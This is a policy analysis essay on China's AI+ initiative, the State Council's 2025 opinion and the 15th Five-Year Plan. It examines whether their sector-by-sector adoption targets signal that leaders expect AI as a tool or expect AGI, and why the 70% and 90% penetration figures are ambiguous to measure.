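# China's AI+ Initiative and 15th Five-Year Plan as Evidence of What Its Leaders Expect from AI

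## The documents and the question they raise

The AI+ initiative is China's national policy of building artificial intelligence (AI) into each sector of its economy and into public services and government. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set numerical targets for the policy in its Document No. 11. Smart devices and intelligent agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) are to exceed a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A penetration rate is the share of some population that uses a technology. In March 2026 China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which includes the policy.

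Officials read such documents for their orders. Outside observers also read them for clues about what China's leaders expect AI to become, and this policy seems to offer one. The plan is to add AI to research, industry, consumption and public administration, much as an earlier government might have added electricity or the internet. This raises the question of whether leaders who expected machines to soon match people at nearly all mental work would be setting adoption targets for 2030.

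Hope (2025), in *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, dates the first appearances of the "AI+" label in local policy to around 2019, when Shanghai opened a pilot zone for AI in manufacturing, transport and daily life. Premier Li Qiang brought the label into national policy on 5 March 2024, when he named an "AI Plus initiative" in his annual Government Work Report. The State Council completed its detailed opinion on the initiative on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan on 23 October 2025, and China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), approved the final plan on 12 March 2026.

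The AI+ Initiative first appeared in a single sentence that also covered big data and "digital industry clusters", according to the official English version in the Fujian provincial government's *New Initiatives*. Two years later, it had its own State Council document and a place in the five-year plan.

### Who writes the documents, and whom they bind

The Government Work Report is the premier's yearly address to the NPC, in which he reviews the past year and sets targets for the next. The State Council's Research Office leads the drafting. Its director, Huang Shouhong, said in Xinhua's *Chief drafter expounds on gov't work report* (2024) that the drafters aim to carry out the decisions of the Party's Central Committee faithfully, and that they sent out more than 4,000 copies of that year's draft and collected over 1,100 suggested revisions. Xi Jinping, who leads the Party, can comment on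 the draft before the premier delivers it. The State Council (2015) reported that Xi held two special meetings of senior Party leaders on that year's text. Once the NPC has approved the report, the ministries write detailed plans to carry it out. A phrase in the report therefore gives the ministries a task, often with little instruction on how to do it. In March 2024, for example, officials learned from the report that the leadership wanted AI+, but little else about it.

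The instruction came with the opinion. An opinion (意见, *yijian*) in this sense is a standard type of official document and has little to do with someone's personal view. CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, a US congressional commission's reprint of the Chinese rules in force since 2012, lists fifteen such types. Leaders use an order to announce major compulsory measures, a notice to pass down matters that lower offices must carry out, and an opinion to put forward views on an important problem and ways of handling it. The definition of an opinion includes no penalty, and in practice opinions tend to leave officials a good deal of choice over method.

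They are still much more than advice. The State Council addressed Document No. 11 to bodies that answer to it, including every provincial government and all of its own ministries and commissions, and these have responded with their own plans. The Chongqing Municipal Government's action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), names Document No. 11 as the policy it implements and commits the city to passing 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and 80% in 2027. The education authorities likewise cite the opinion's requirements as a basis for their own plan, translated by CSET as *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026). So an opinion can reliably get officials to produce a plan and show activity, but it is less clear whether it can get them to produce the result.

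The Party's recommendations carry more political weight than either of these. The Central Committee, a body of some two hundred full members that meets about once a year, issues them every five years, before the government finishes its own plan. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) as "highly authoritative", but also as a long list of often unrelated priorities. ("Proposal" and "recommendations" are two translations of the same Chinese word.) The recommendations are guidance on what the plan must contain, and they give ministries direction rather than a list of projects.

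For decades, the recommendations' authority over the plan rested on custom. That changed when the NPC passed the Law on National Development Plans on the same day it approved the final plan. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026), this is the first Chinese statute to assign detailed roles to Party documents and institutions. Article 7 of the adopted text, reproduced in Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), requires the State Council to organise the drafting of each five-year plan on the basis of the Party's recommendations.

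The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, then drafts the plan itself with other departments. The Party's central leadership and the State Council both deliberate on the draft before the State Council submits it to the NPC. Little is left to settle by that stage. Before the 2026 session opened, NPC Observer expected delegates to approve every document put to them.

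Five-year plans once set output quotas. Harris (2026) writes in *Plenums and Plans in China* that by the 2000s detailed growth targets were giving way to broader frameworks for policy priorities, and that in 2006 the government replaced *jihua*, the word for "plan" in the title, with *guihua*, which has a looser sense of strategic guidance.

Even looser guidance can be binding. According to Wei's text of the new law, national plans for particular sectors and regions must follow the five-year plan, and provinces must send their drafts to the planning ministry so that it can align them. Central government money goes first to the tasks and projects that the plan names. The government breaks the plan's main indicators down into yearly targets, and progress on the plan is an "important reference" in judging how well regions and departments perform. Officials who abuse their power or neglect their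 duty in this work face legal liability.

The last of these provisions may be the weakest. *Two Sessions*, by the advisory firm China Policy, argues that the rules on accountability for unauthorised changes to a plan are too vague to be effective. The budget and the performance review probably matter more to an ambitious official than the threat of prosecution.

The Party's recommendations carry the most authority, followed by the final plan, and then by the premier's annual report and the State Council's opinions. The planning law does not rank a work report against an opinion, but in the case of AI+, the report named the priority and the opinion supplied the detail. The opinion came out two months before the recommendations and more than half a year before the plan, though, and AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds many formulations in the final plan that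 are nearly verbatim from the opinion. Agreement between the plan and the opinion therefore shows that the policy has the backing of the highest authorities, but it does not amount to two independent forecasts of where AI is going.

### Diffusion, general-purpose technology and AGI

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through firms, households and public bodies. A country doesn't have to invent a technology to use it well, and inventing it doesn't guarantee good use. The 70% and 90% targets are diffusion targets, so officials could meet them without any Chinese laboratory making a scientific advance.

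A general-purpose technology raises productivity across many sectors over decades. Electricity is the usual example. American factories could buy electric power from the late nineteenth century, but the large gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had replaced the single big motor in buildings designed for steam with many small ones and rearranged the shop floor around them. On this account, most of the benefit comes from slow changes that users make to their own work. A government that thinks of AI this way has a good reason to care about diffusion.

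Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. People had to reorganise factories to use electricity, but an AI system that could do nearly any mental job could also do much of the adapting itself, including redesigning processes, writing software and even carrying out the next round of AI research. The adaptation that was slow with electricity might therefore happen quickly with AGI, though this is disputed. The final plan contains a short phrase about exploring paths to 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean something less dramatic.

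### What the leaders might believe

The question is whether planning for AI sector by sector shows that China's leaders expect AI to be a tool. This is hard to answer partly because people use "tool" for two different expectations and often confuse a third with them.

China's leaders might think of AI as an ordinary software tool that makes some tasks cheaper but leaves the economy much as it was. A government that believed this might give AI a line in its digital upgrading programme, next to broadband and industrial software. Chinese leaders seem to have held a similar view not long ago. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that between 2017 and early 2020 these leaders understood AI mainly through particular applications, such as speech recognition and surveillance cameras, "rather than as a transformative platform technology".

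Or they might think that AI will remake the economy over decades, as electricity did. A government that believed this might set staged adoption goals for the next ten years and pay for the chips, data and training that every sector would need.

Leaders might instead think that AGI will arrive soon and change everything. A government that believed this might steer its scarce chips and money to the few developers most likely to build AGI, and prepare for losing control of such systems and for a collapse in the demand for human labour. It would have less reason to care what share of devices ran AI in 2030, since it would expect the systems it was telling ministries to adopt today to be obsolete by then.

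Beijing's recent documents are hard to reconcile with the belief that it sees AI as an ordinary tool. In an explainer that Hope quotes, the NDRC called AI "the core engine of a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation". The State Council opened its opinion with the hope of "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, such changes move a society from one historical stage to the next. Some of this language is normal in Chinese official prose, which often invokes revolution, but officials would not describe a routine software improvement this way.

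The harder question is whether China's leaders expect AI to transform the economy gradually or expect AGI soon. The documents' big language does not settle this, because someone who believed either could have written those sentences. There are two competing readings. On the tool reading, the leaders expect a powerful productivity technology, perhaps a transformative one, but do not expect AGI in the years they are planning for. The Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* (2026) points in this direction, summarizing the science and technology agenda as "Diffusion, not development". AI Safety in China also judges that Beijing is still focused on nearer-term applications, though it treats the mention of AGI as notable. On the combined reading, the leaders are pursuing both diffusion and general AI, so their emphasis on use does not show that they disbelieve in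 AGI.

The sector-by-sector format is weaker evidence than it seems that China's leaders see AI as a tool. The State Council was writing to ministries and provinces, each of which runs a sector or a territory, and it would divide almost any technology by sector for that audience. A government convinced that AGI was five years away would still want better hospitals and factories in the meantime, and would still have to tell the health and industry ministries what to do.

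The way the documents are produced adds to the difficulty. The planning law requires planners to forecast, through research into development trends before drafting starts and an analysis of the development environment in the plan itself. But the published documents contain only the part of the forecast that the Party and the ministries could agree on and were willing to show to foreign governments. That part may not match what Xi or any other leader privately expects. The plan also doesn't have to cover every possibility. If circumstances change, the State Council can propose an adjustment, which then needs the Party leadership's consent and the approval of the NPC's Standing Committee. Leaders who thought AGI had a fair chance of arriving by 2030 could therefore publish a plan for a world without it and amend the plan later if AGI arrived.

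The documents can still serve as evidence, but the passages that bureaucratic habit cannot explain deserve the closest scrutiny. A government that confidently expected AGI within the plan period would struggle to write down ordinary growth and employment figures for 2030, whichever ministry it was addressing.

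## What the August 2025 AI+ opinion orders

The State Council approved the AI+ opinion on 31 July 2025, three weeks before the date on the document, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. The opinion is ten pages long in English translation. It states its aims, lists six areas where officials are to apply AI and eight kinds of support they are to provide, and ends with a paragraph on who is responsible.

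When the opinion came out, an NDRC official explained why the government thought China needed one. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) reports that the official listed "divergent views on the role of AI", a mismatch between what suppliers offered and what users wanted, and "last-mile" obstacles that stopped projects short of real use. The last two are problems with putting existing AI to use. The first amounts to an admission that China had no settled view of what AI was for, though the official didn't say who disagreed with whom.

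### The aims

The opinion's opening sentence is its most ambitious. In it, the State Council says it wants AI to bring "revolutionary leaps", "reshape humanity's paradigms of production and living", and form a "smart economy and smart society" in which people and machines work together.

By 2027 AI should be part of everyday practice in all six areas, and by 2030 the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. The 70% and 90% adoption figures belong to these two dates. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of economy and society, to help it achieve "socialist modernization". The Party had set that goal for 2035 before the AI+ policy, as Sheehan points out in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*

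The wording of the 2027 goal is weak evidence that China is racing other countries. In the English translation above, China will "take the lead in achieving" the integration of AI with the six fields, which can be read as a challenge to foreign rivals. The Chinese phrase, 率先实现 (*shuaixian shixian*), can also mean just that these six fields should get there first. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, the integration happens "ahead of schedule".

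The State Council bases its plans on China's plentiful data, its complete industrial system and its many "application scenarios", a stock phrase for places such as mines, hospital wards and city streets where people can use a technology. Data helps people both build and use AI models, while the other two are advantages in using them. The NDRC posted an explainer the day the opinion came out with a similar list that has market size in place of data, and neither list includes leading laboratories or chips.

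Officials still wanted to move quickly. At a briefing three days after the opinion was published, Huo Fupeng, who runs an innovation centre under the NDRC, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for deploying AI, as Xinhua reported in *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025).

### How "AI + sector" works

Sheehan traces the plus sign in "AI+" to the "Internet+" plan of 2015 and reads it as joining a technology to a sector, as in AI + manufacturing or AI + healthcare. Geopolitechs notes that AI was only the eleventh sub-item in the 2015 plan.

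Internet+ mostly connected people. Geopolitechs gives the examples of Meituan, which linked diners to restaurants and delivery riders, and Didi, which linked passengers to drivers. The food and the cars stayed the same. AI+ is supposed to also change how people make products or provide services.

The NDRC's explainer treats this contrast as central to the policy. Zhou Min, deputy director of the State Information Center, wrote it, and Backer (2025) reprints it in *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题*. Zhou describes the essence of Internet+ as "connection", which brought quantitative change, and that of AI+ as "empowerment", which brings qualitative change because machines become able to analyse and decide for themselves. Zhou writes that the aim is to raise AI from a "technological tool" to a "core engine" that reorganises production. The explainer is meant to promote a new policy, but the NDRC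 chose to publish it.

The orders themselves are more practical. In nearly every area, they call for using AI to achieve something the sector already wanted. Without the words "AI" and "intelligent", the paragraph on farming would be an ordinary agricultural policy calling for better breeding, better machinery, sounder management, protection against risk and more capable farmers. Apart from the drones and robots, an agriculture ministry would have wanted much the same forty years ago.

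The sector-by-sector format makes the policy easy for officials to follow, because they don't have to work out what purpose farming would serve in a world of thinking machines. Another reason not to read the format as a forecast is that "AI + farming" could describe either a program that spots diseased leaves or a system that could run the whole farm.

The NDRC has kept to this approach. At a press conference in November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the ministry would start with individual uses of AI, giving priority to dangerous and exhausting work such as mining, work at height and disaster relief (Yicai, 2026). It would then proceed industry by industry and let practical use drive technical innovation.

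### The six areas

The opinion puts science and technology first. The State Council orders officials to build large scientific models faster, upgrade research facilities with AI and create shared datasets. It wants AI to speed up both discovery "from zero to one", meaning the first appearance of something new, and the step "from 1 to N", in which engineers refine and spread it.

Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, a consultancy's reading of the opinion, explains why science comes first in the list by calling it a force multiplier for all the other goals. The Party has also long taught that science and technology are the primary productive force, and an NDRC official repeated this in an interview that Beijing News (2026) published. Putting science first may therefore reflect habit as much as a bet on AI-driven discovery.

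The State Council's requests under this heading are better evidence of what it expects from AI than the heading's position among the six areas. It asks for "new AI-driven scientific research paradigms", meaning a change in how scientists work, which is closer than anything else in the six areas to what people who expect AGI hope for. But it doesn't mention using AI to speed up AI research, which many of those hopes depend on. The fields it names for joint work with AI are biomanufacturing, quantum technology and sixth-generation mobile networks.

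The science section also covers philosophy. Scholars are to study AI's deep effects on human judgement and ethics, and to develop a theory of "AI for good". Trivium China links this to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because alignment requires understanding people. That reading may be generous, since the wording concerns AI's effects on people and doesn't mention how the systems themselves behave.

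In industry, the State Council wants AI used at every stage, from design and pilot testing to production and service. Most of this means upgrading what already exists, with better industrial software, supply chains that match supply to demand, and production processes that AI helps to tune. Service businesses are to try combining staffed and unstaffed service, and to use intelligent agents in fields such as law, finance and logistics.

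The industrial section orders officials not only to upgrade existing industry but also to nurture "AI-native" enterprises, whose "underlying architectures and operational logic are based on AI". An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot is adding AI to an old business, whereas an AI-native insurer would start from what AI can do and hire people for the rest. Such firms do not fully fit the formula of AI plus an existing sector, because the firm and perhaps the sector would not exist without the AI.

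The consumption section lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. The State Council also wants apps that save people time or keep them company, and it hopes for "cognitive and emotional consumption" and products that combine AI with the metaverse, low-altitude flight or brain-computer interfaces. Pu Songtao, a researcher at a government-linked industry institute, told Economic Information Daily that household consumption and industry would probably be the first areas to use AI on a large scale, with information services leading in homes and robots in factories.

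The livelihoods heading covers work, learning and daily life. Schools are to use smart learning partners and virtual teachers and to put more weight on ability than on memorised knowledge. The State Council wants AI to take on jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and adds a sentence on softening AI's effects on employment. It also wants AI to help with diagnosis, childcare and the care of old and disabled people, and to offer "emotional comfort and companionship".

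The opinion's main order on governance is to build public services that identify what a citizen needs and handle the paperwork from start to finish. It also orders officials to use AI in public tenders, disaster warning, policing and environmental monitoring. Trivium China thinks the lines on identifying information and handling risks online probably refer to censorship. The opinion also calls for a public security system that includes "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots". Trivium China quoted this passage and told readers it would explain the meaning later.

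The sixth area, global cooperation, is foreign policy rather than a plan to add AI to an existing process. The State Council wants to treat AI as an "international public good", help poorer countries develop their own AI, keep the technology open-source and accessible, and give the United Nations the main role in governing it.

### From an order to a clinic

The eight supports are meant to turn such orders into something people use, and medical care is an example. The State Council wants health assistants to be available to everyone, and AI to be used in "assisted diagnosis", health management and health insurance, to make *jiceng* (grassroots) medical care much more capable and efficient. This is the lowest tier of the system, where village clinics and neighbourhood health centres treat everyday complaints.

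A company building a diagnostic assistant for those clinics would need patient data, which hospitals have little reason to share. The data item tells officials to settle who owns data and to explore paying suppliers based on how much value their data adds. According to Trivium China, poor incentives have left the most valuable Chinese data scattered among separate holders, and legal protection and payment are meant to encourage them to share it.

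The company then has to test whether the assistant works outside the laboratory. The State Council orders "national AI application pilot bases" for this purpose. The Chinese name borrows a manufacturing term, *zhongshi*, for the trial stage between a laboratory sample and mass production. According to gmt8press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), a translation of the ministry's answers to reporters, the bases will cover fields including manufacturing, healthcare, transport, finance and energy, and will provide computing power, data and models under common standards. Zhou's explainer describes leading institutions in each industry running the bases with AI companies and research institutes. A small developer could use the shared equipment and data without assembling its own.

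The same item tells officials to improve the rules for tolerating trial and error, because some trials will fail and officials who fear blame may avoid running them. It also encourages firms that rent out models and agents as a service, which would suit a village clinic with no engineers. The talent item adds AI teaching at every level of education, and the item on law and finance adds government purchasing and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return.

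The open-source item allows universities to count students' contributions to open-source projects towards course credit. Those contributions could give the clinic's developer free models and tools to build on. Trivium China attributes officials' enthusiasm for open source to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose freely downloadable models spread around the world in early 2025.

If everything works, a doctor or nurse in a small clinic would diagnose patients more accurately and see more of them. A better model would help, but this doesn't require a scientific breakthrough in AI, and staff would still treat the patients. The more ambitious hope that AI will find new cures belongs under science, where Zhou names biomedicine as a priority.

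The last paragraph of the opinion puts the Party in charge throughout and tells the NDRC to coordinate. Every region and department is to adapt the work to local conditions, copy what succeeds elsewhere and build public support. The State Council names no other ministry in this paragraph, and it does not mention a sum of money anywhere in the opinion. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney observes that the plan does not specify exactly which activities officials must undertake. Within days of the opinion, the NDRC was warning officials against a "follow-the-crowd" approach (Fortune, 2025).

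### Models, computing power and the missing AGI

Only four sentences of the opinion cover building better models, about as much space as farming gets. They make up item 7, the first of the eight supports. The State Council asks for basic theory, new model architectures, more efficient ways to train and run models, better handling of complex tasks, and a system for testing what models can do. Trivium China reads the emphasis on efficiency as a way around American chip controls, an attempt to get by with fewer advanced chips if China can't buy enough.

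Item 7 also supports "multi-path technology exploration". This may mean the State Council isn't sure that today's large language models will lead to human-level AI, and its support for basic theory may mean it cares about more than applications. It doesn't say where it expects any of these paths to lead.

But counting the sentences in item 7 understates the leaders' interest in advanced AI. The item on computing power calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which developers need mainly to train and run the largest models. The item on talent urges young researchers to enter AI's "uncharted territories". Leaders with no interest in advanced AI would have less reason to include either.

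Still, the computing item ends with a call for computing power that is "accessible to all, easy to use, cost-effective". That is hard to reconcile with reserving scarce chips for the few laboratories most likely to build AGI. The State Council may want both, but its stated preference is for wide access, and it doesn't say who should go without when there are too few chips.

The opinion doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Trivium China calls this a "glaring omission", and Sheehan notes that the document doesn't cite AGI as the driver of the changes it predicts. Zhou's explainer doesn't mention AGI either, although Zhou had more freedom to speculate. The nearest it comes is a phrase about combining general and specialised models in research. An omission is weaker evidence than a denial, but lack of space can't explain this one, because the opinion mentions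 the metaverse and AI in philosophy.

The State Council warns of black-box models, whose workings nobody can inspect; hallucinations, in which a model presents falsehoods as fact; and algorithmic bias. A hospital or bank might find these faults in a product it had bought. The State Council does not list systems that escape human control or AI that helps someone build a weapon among the risks.

The State Council tells officials to set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Such a system could cover more serious dangers than those listed. The State Council also wants AI to be "controllable", but this is only weak evidence that it fears humans could lose control of AI. In Chinese technology policy the word often means independence from foreign suppliers, and Zhou uses it this way, alongside a call for resilient supply chains.

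### Tool words and revolutionary words

The opinion contains two vocabularies, often within the same section. The phrases below come from the State Council's text or closely follow it.

| Part of the opinion | Wording that suits a tool | Wording that promises more |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | AI "empowering high-quality development" | "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" |
| Science | better research tools and platforms | new ways of doing research, faster discovery |
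| Industry | upgrading, process optimisation | AI-native enterprises |
| Livelihoods | health assistants, learning partners | new forms of organisation for people and machines |
| Governance | faster paperwork, supervision of tenders | "human-computer symbiosis" |

The opinion's grander phrases tend to appear in openings and headings, and the orders under them are often modest. The clearest example is the paragraph titled "Human-computer symbiosis", which orders officials to modernise city infrastructure, bring AI services to villages, run social experiments with AI, and improve government paperwork and public tenders. The research and AI-native items are exceptions because the orders themselves are ambitious.

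Understanding the opinion's language about productive forces requires knowing both what Marx meant by the term and how Chinese officials use it now. In Marx, productive forces are what a society produces with, including its workers' skills, its tools and its technology. Relations of production are the arrangements under which people produce, such as who owns the machines, who works for whom and who gets the proceeds. Marx argued that the forces grow until the old relations hold them back, and that those relations then give way, as feudal obligations gave way to wage labour. Taken literally, the opinion's opening sentence would mean that the State Council expects AI to make capitalism, or Chinese socialism, obsolete in roughly the same way.

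Chinese officials use the terms more loosely. In the Beijing News interview, the NDRC official said that relations of production must fit the needs of productive forces, and gave this as a reason to reform economic and scientific institutions and improve market rules. Zhou's explainer calls for new institutions and rules suited to AI, so that the technology doesn't widen existing gaps and everyone shares in the gains. In this usage, the new property rights in data would already count as a change in the relations of production, one that China could make without AGI.

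Zhou's contrast between quantitative and qualitative change belongs to the same tradition. The textbook example is water, which warms degree by degree and then turns to steam. The contrast implies that AI will make the economy different in kind, but does not indicate how capable the AI must be.

The word "tool" is no more precise. Zhou wrote that AI should rise above being a technological tool. The next day, China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) called AI "an essential tool" for new quality productive forces, Xi's term for growth driven by technology and higher productivity. The ministry and the newspaper probably didn't notice a contradiction.

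In an article that Backer reprints from the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, the sociologist Shi Ying calls AI a tool but expects at least as much from it as most AGI enthusiasts do. Shi writes that productivity grew by addition in farming societies and by multiplication in industrial ones, and will grow exponentially in the intelligent society, which will bear out Marx's predictions about communism. Shi also insists that AI can never be anything but a tool, because humans wrote its algorithms and give it orders. Shi is an academic and doesn't speak for the State Council. But Shi uses "tool" to say who is in charge, and that is compatible with almost any view of how capable AI will become.

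## What the 70% and 90% targets measure

The State Council's adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 are less concrete than they look, because it never said what it was counting. They seem to be its most exact statement about where AI is going, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called them "striking, concrete targets" a week after the opinion came out.

The State Council text calls for the "penetration rate of applications such as new-generation intelligent terminals and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027, in the newsletter Sinocism's translation (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超70%). "Terminals" are devices such as phones, cars and robots. The 2030 goal has the same wording, with 90% in place of 70%.

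The Chinese text uses the same word for the rate in both the 2027 and 2030 targets, 普及率 (*pujilü*), from a verb that means to make something common everywhere. Some English translations use two different terms. CSET's translation of the State Council text has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, and Geopolitechs has "usage rate" for 2027 and "penetration" for 2030. Someone who read only the English could conclude that China planned to measure two different things, perhaps ownership first and use later, but the Chinese text doesn't support that reading.

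Translations also differ on what the targets cover. CSET's includes only smart devices and agents, while Sinocism's includes applications "such as" these. *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026), an English-language article from the state news agency Xinhua, is close to Sinocism's version and describes the 2030 goal as covering applications "including" agents and devices.

Two Chinese words make the target ambiguous. 等 (*deng*) after a list can mean "and so on" or just mark the end of the list. 应用 (*yingyong*) can mean an application, in the sense of an app, or the act of applying something. "Applications such as" is probably the more natural reading, and it makes the target easier to meet. A hospital program that reads X-rays would count as an application of AI, even though it is neither a new kind of device nor an agent. *China's AI blueprint* (2025), an editorial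 in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, restates the target even more loosely, as the penetration rate of "AI technology", with no mention of devices or agents.

### Seventy percent of what?

The State Council did not say what its penetration rates are percentages of. Geopolitechs interprets the 70% target as AI assistants and AI hardware becoming daily necessities for over 70% of people in China. It compares the pace to the spread of the payment apps WeChat Pay and Alipay between 2015 and 2018. IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes the figures as AI penetration in key sectors. Sia and Yang (2025), in *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Synced, take the 90% target to cover nearly every industry, every organisation and most individual users.

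Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with a background in law or policy, whether the percentages apply to the six areas or to the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most also said the text isn't clear. The six areas would be an odd denominator, because it might be possible to measure AI's penetration of industry or consumption, but it is hard to know what 70% of global cooperation would mean.

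Ordinary Chinese usage doesn't settle the question either. Chinese statisticians use 普及率 for the share of people who are online, which favours the Geopolitechs reading, but also for the number of mobile phones per hundred people, which is well over 100. If they counted AI devices the same way, a country where half the people owned two each would score 100%.

It is also unclear whether a person must both own a new device and use an agent to count toward the target, or whether either is enough. If either is enough, anyone who buys a recent phone helps to meet the target. Requiring both would make it much harder to meet. The State Council might also have meant separate 70% targets for devices and agents.

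For devices, the percentage depends on whether officials count sales or devices in use. Suppose every phone sold from today were an AI phone and people replaced their phones every four years. AI phones would immediately make up 100% of sales, but after a year they would be only about a quarter of the phones in use.

The targets are vaguest about what counts as using AI. In another invented example, an economy has 100 firms. Eighty have bought an AI tool, 30 use one every week, and eight let agents run a business process from start to finish. AI's penetration rate is 80%, 30% or 8%, depending on which of these counts as use, and only the first exceeds the 2027 target of 70%.

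Officials could also truthfully report different figures by changing the denominator. If the eight firms with agents employ 40% of all workers, an official could report 40% of workers instead of 8% of firms. If the 100 firms belong to ten industries and at least one firm in each has bought an AI tool, an official could report that AI has penetrated 100% of industries.

### The figures so far

Published Chinese figures vary about as widely as those in the invented economy. The highest comes from the NDRC and appears in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Two days later, the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) reported several lower figures for manufacturing. Xinhua's article on agents includes a survey of firms that use them, and TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives a count of the agents themselves.

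| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% (reported December 2026) | "Overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries | Xinhua, from the NDRC |
| 34.2% (first half of 2026) | Penetration of AI in "key scenarios" at larger manufacturers | Economic Daily |
| Over 30% (end of September 2026) | Share of larger manufacturers that use AI | Economic Daily |
| 10.6% (end of September 2026) | Share of larger manufacturers that use large AI models to change their business | Economic Daily |
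| 40.3% (first half of 2026) | Share of enterprises that use AI agents | Xinhua, from the Shaqiu think tank |
| Over 700 million (first half of 2026) | People who use generative AI | Economic Daily |
| 4.95 million (2026) | Active AI agents in China | TechNode |

If the NDRC's 80% measured the same thing as the State Council's target, China would have met its 2027 goal more than a year early. Xinhua doesn't make that claim, and it doesn't define "key industries" or "penetration", so nobody outside the NDRC can check the number.

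The 80% is hard to interpret because fewer than half of larger manufacturers seem to use AI at all, and manufacturing ought to be a key industry, since the NDRC is building pilot bases for it. (The official threshold for "larger" is 20 million yuan in yearly revenue, so the group includes many medium-sized firms.) Either the key industries are mostly ones where AI spread early, such as finance or telecoms, or the ministry is using a measure that is easy to meet, such as the share of industries in which somebody uses AI. The second seems more likely, but that is a guess.

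The 34.2% figure is better sourced. The National Bureau of Statistics gave an updated figure of more than a third at a press conference on 19 October 2026, according to *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过了1/3* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网. The bureau used the same term as the State Council's target, 应用普及率, which here probably means the share of important factory tasks in which firms use AI. So Chinese statisticians can measure this kind of rate once they are told what to count, and in manufacturing it is about half of what the 2027 target would require.

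Manufacturing also has a 70% figure that a minister could cite as good news. Economic Daily reports that AI is already part of more than 70% of business scenarios in the top grade of "smart factory".

Officials also give counts with no denominator. At an NDRC press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng said that China had more than 56,000 smart factories, as National Business Daily (2026) reported. The statistics bureau's breakdown shows that this figure is for the basic grade. About 9,000 factories had reached the advanced grade and about 500 the "excellent" grade. The difference between the basic and "excellent" grades is similar to the difference between buying a tool and reorganising a business around it.

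According to the Shaqiu survey, the share of Chinese enterprises using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. Most of today's agents run on large models, so the 40.3% figure seems hard to reconcile with only about 11% of larger manufacturers using large models. Service firms may be far ahead of factories, or Shaqiu may have surveyed firms that were already keen on AI. Xinhua doesn't describe the sample. The rise is more believable than either level, provided Shaqiu asked similar firms the same question both times.

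Even firms that use agents may not get much out of them yet. Xinhua cites the Shaqiu figures alongside a global survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 88% of organisations were building agents into their systems and 24% reported a return on investment from several uses of AI. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-linked institute, told Xinhua that firms hold back from using agents in their core operations because the agents aren't reliable enough over long tasks. The experts Hope cites similarly complained in 2025 that the adoption of AI in existing sectors was still superficial.

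China's 700 million generative AI users are about half of its population. If the target refers to people, and if chatting with a generative AI model counts, then in mid-2026 China was about 20 percentage points short of its 2027 goal, with a year and a half to go. Either assumption could be wrong. A chatbot that only answers questions isn't an agent by most definitions, and Economic Daily doesn't say how often someone must use generative AI to count as a user.

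Counting the agents themselves gives a much smaller number. China's 4.95 million active agents in 2026 amount to about one for every 280 people. The forecast in TechNode's article is 197 million by 2030, which would be growth of about 150% a year. That would still be only one agent for every seven people. The same forecast is for 2.2 billion agents worldwide by 2030.

The global numbers match those of the research firm IDC, so the Chinese ones probably use the same concept of an active agent. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) traces the concept to Robin Li, founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who proposed counting "daily active agents", the number of agents that complete tasks for people each day. Li prefers this measure to counting users or tokens (the small units of text that AI models process).

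You can't turn this count of agents into a penetration rate, because the number of agents per user varies widely. Zhang Qianchao, a Hangzhou business owner interviewed by Xinhua, uses around 80 agents to sell custom baseball caps abroad. ZTE, a telecoms company, also has about 80 for a manufacturing base in Nanjing. A bank could serve millions of customers with a single agent. China could have 197 million agents in 2030 whether nearly everyone uses them or most people never do.

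### Signals that officials still have to answer

Sheehan thinks none of this matters much. Chinese leaders often write targets in high-level technology plans too vaguely to measure precisely, and Sheehan argues that the targets matter for the signal they send and the reaction they set off among officials, companies and investors. Sheehan takes the ambiguity of the 70% and 90% figures as a sign that they are "more gestural than actual". Sheehan also thinks nobody could measure them even if the State Council had written them clearly, and calls them "wildly optimistic, borderline impossible".

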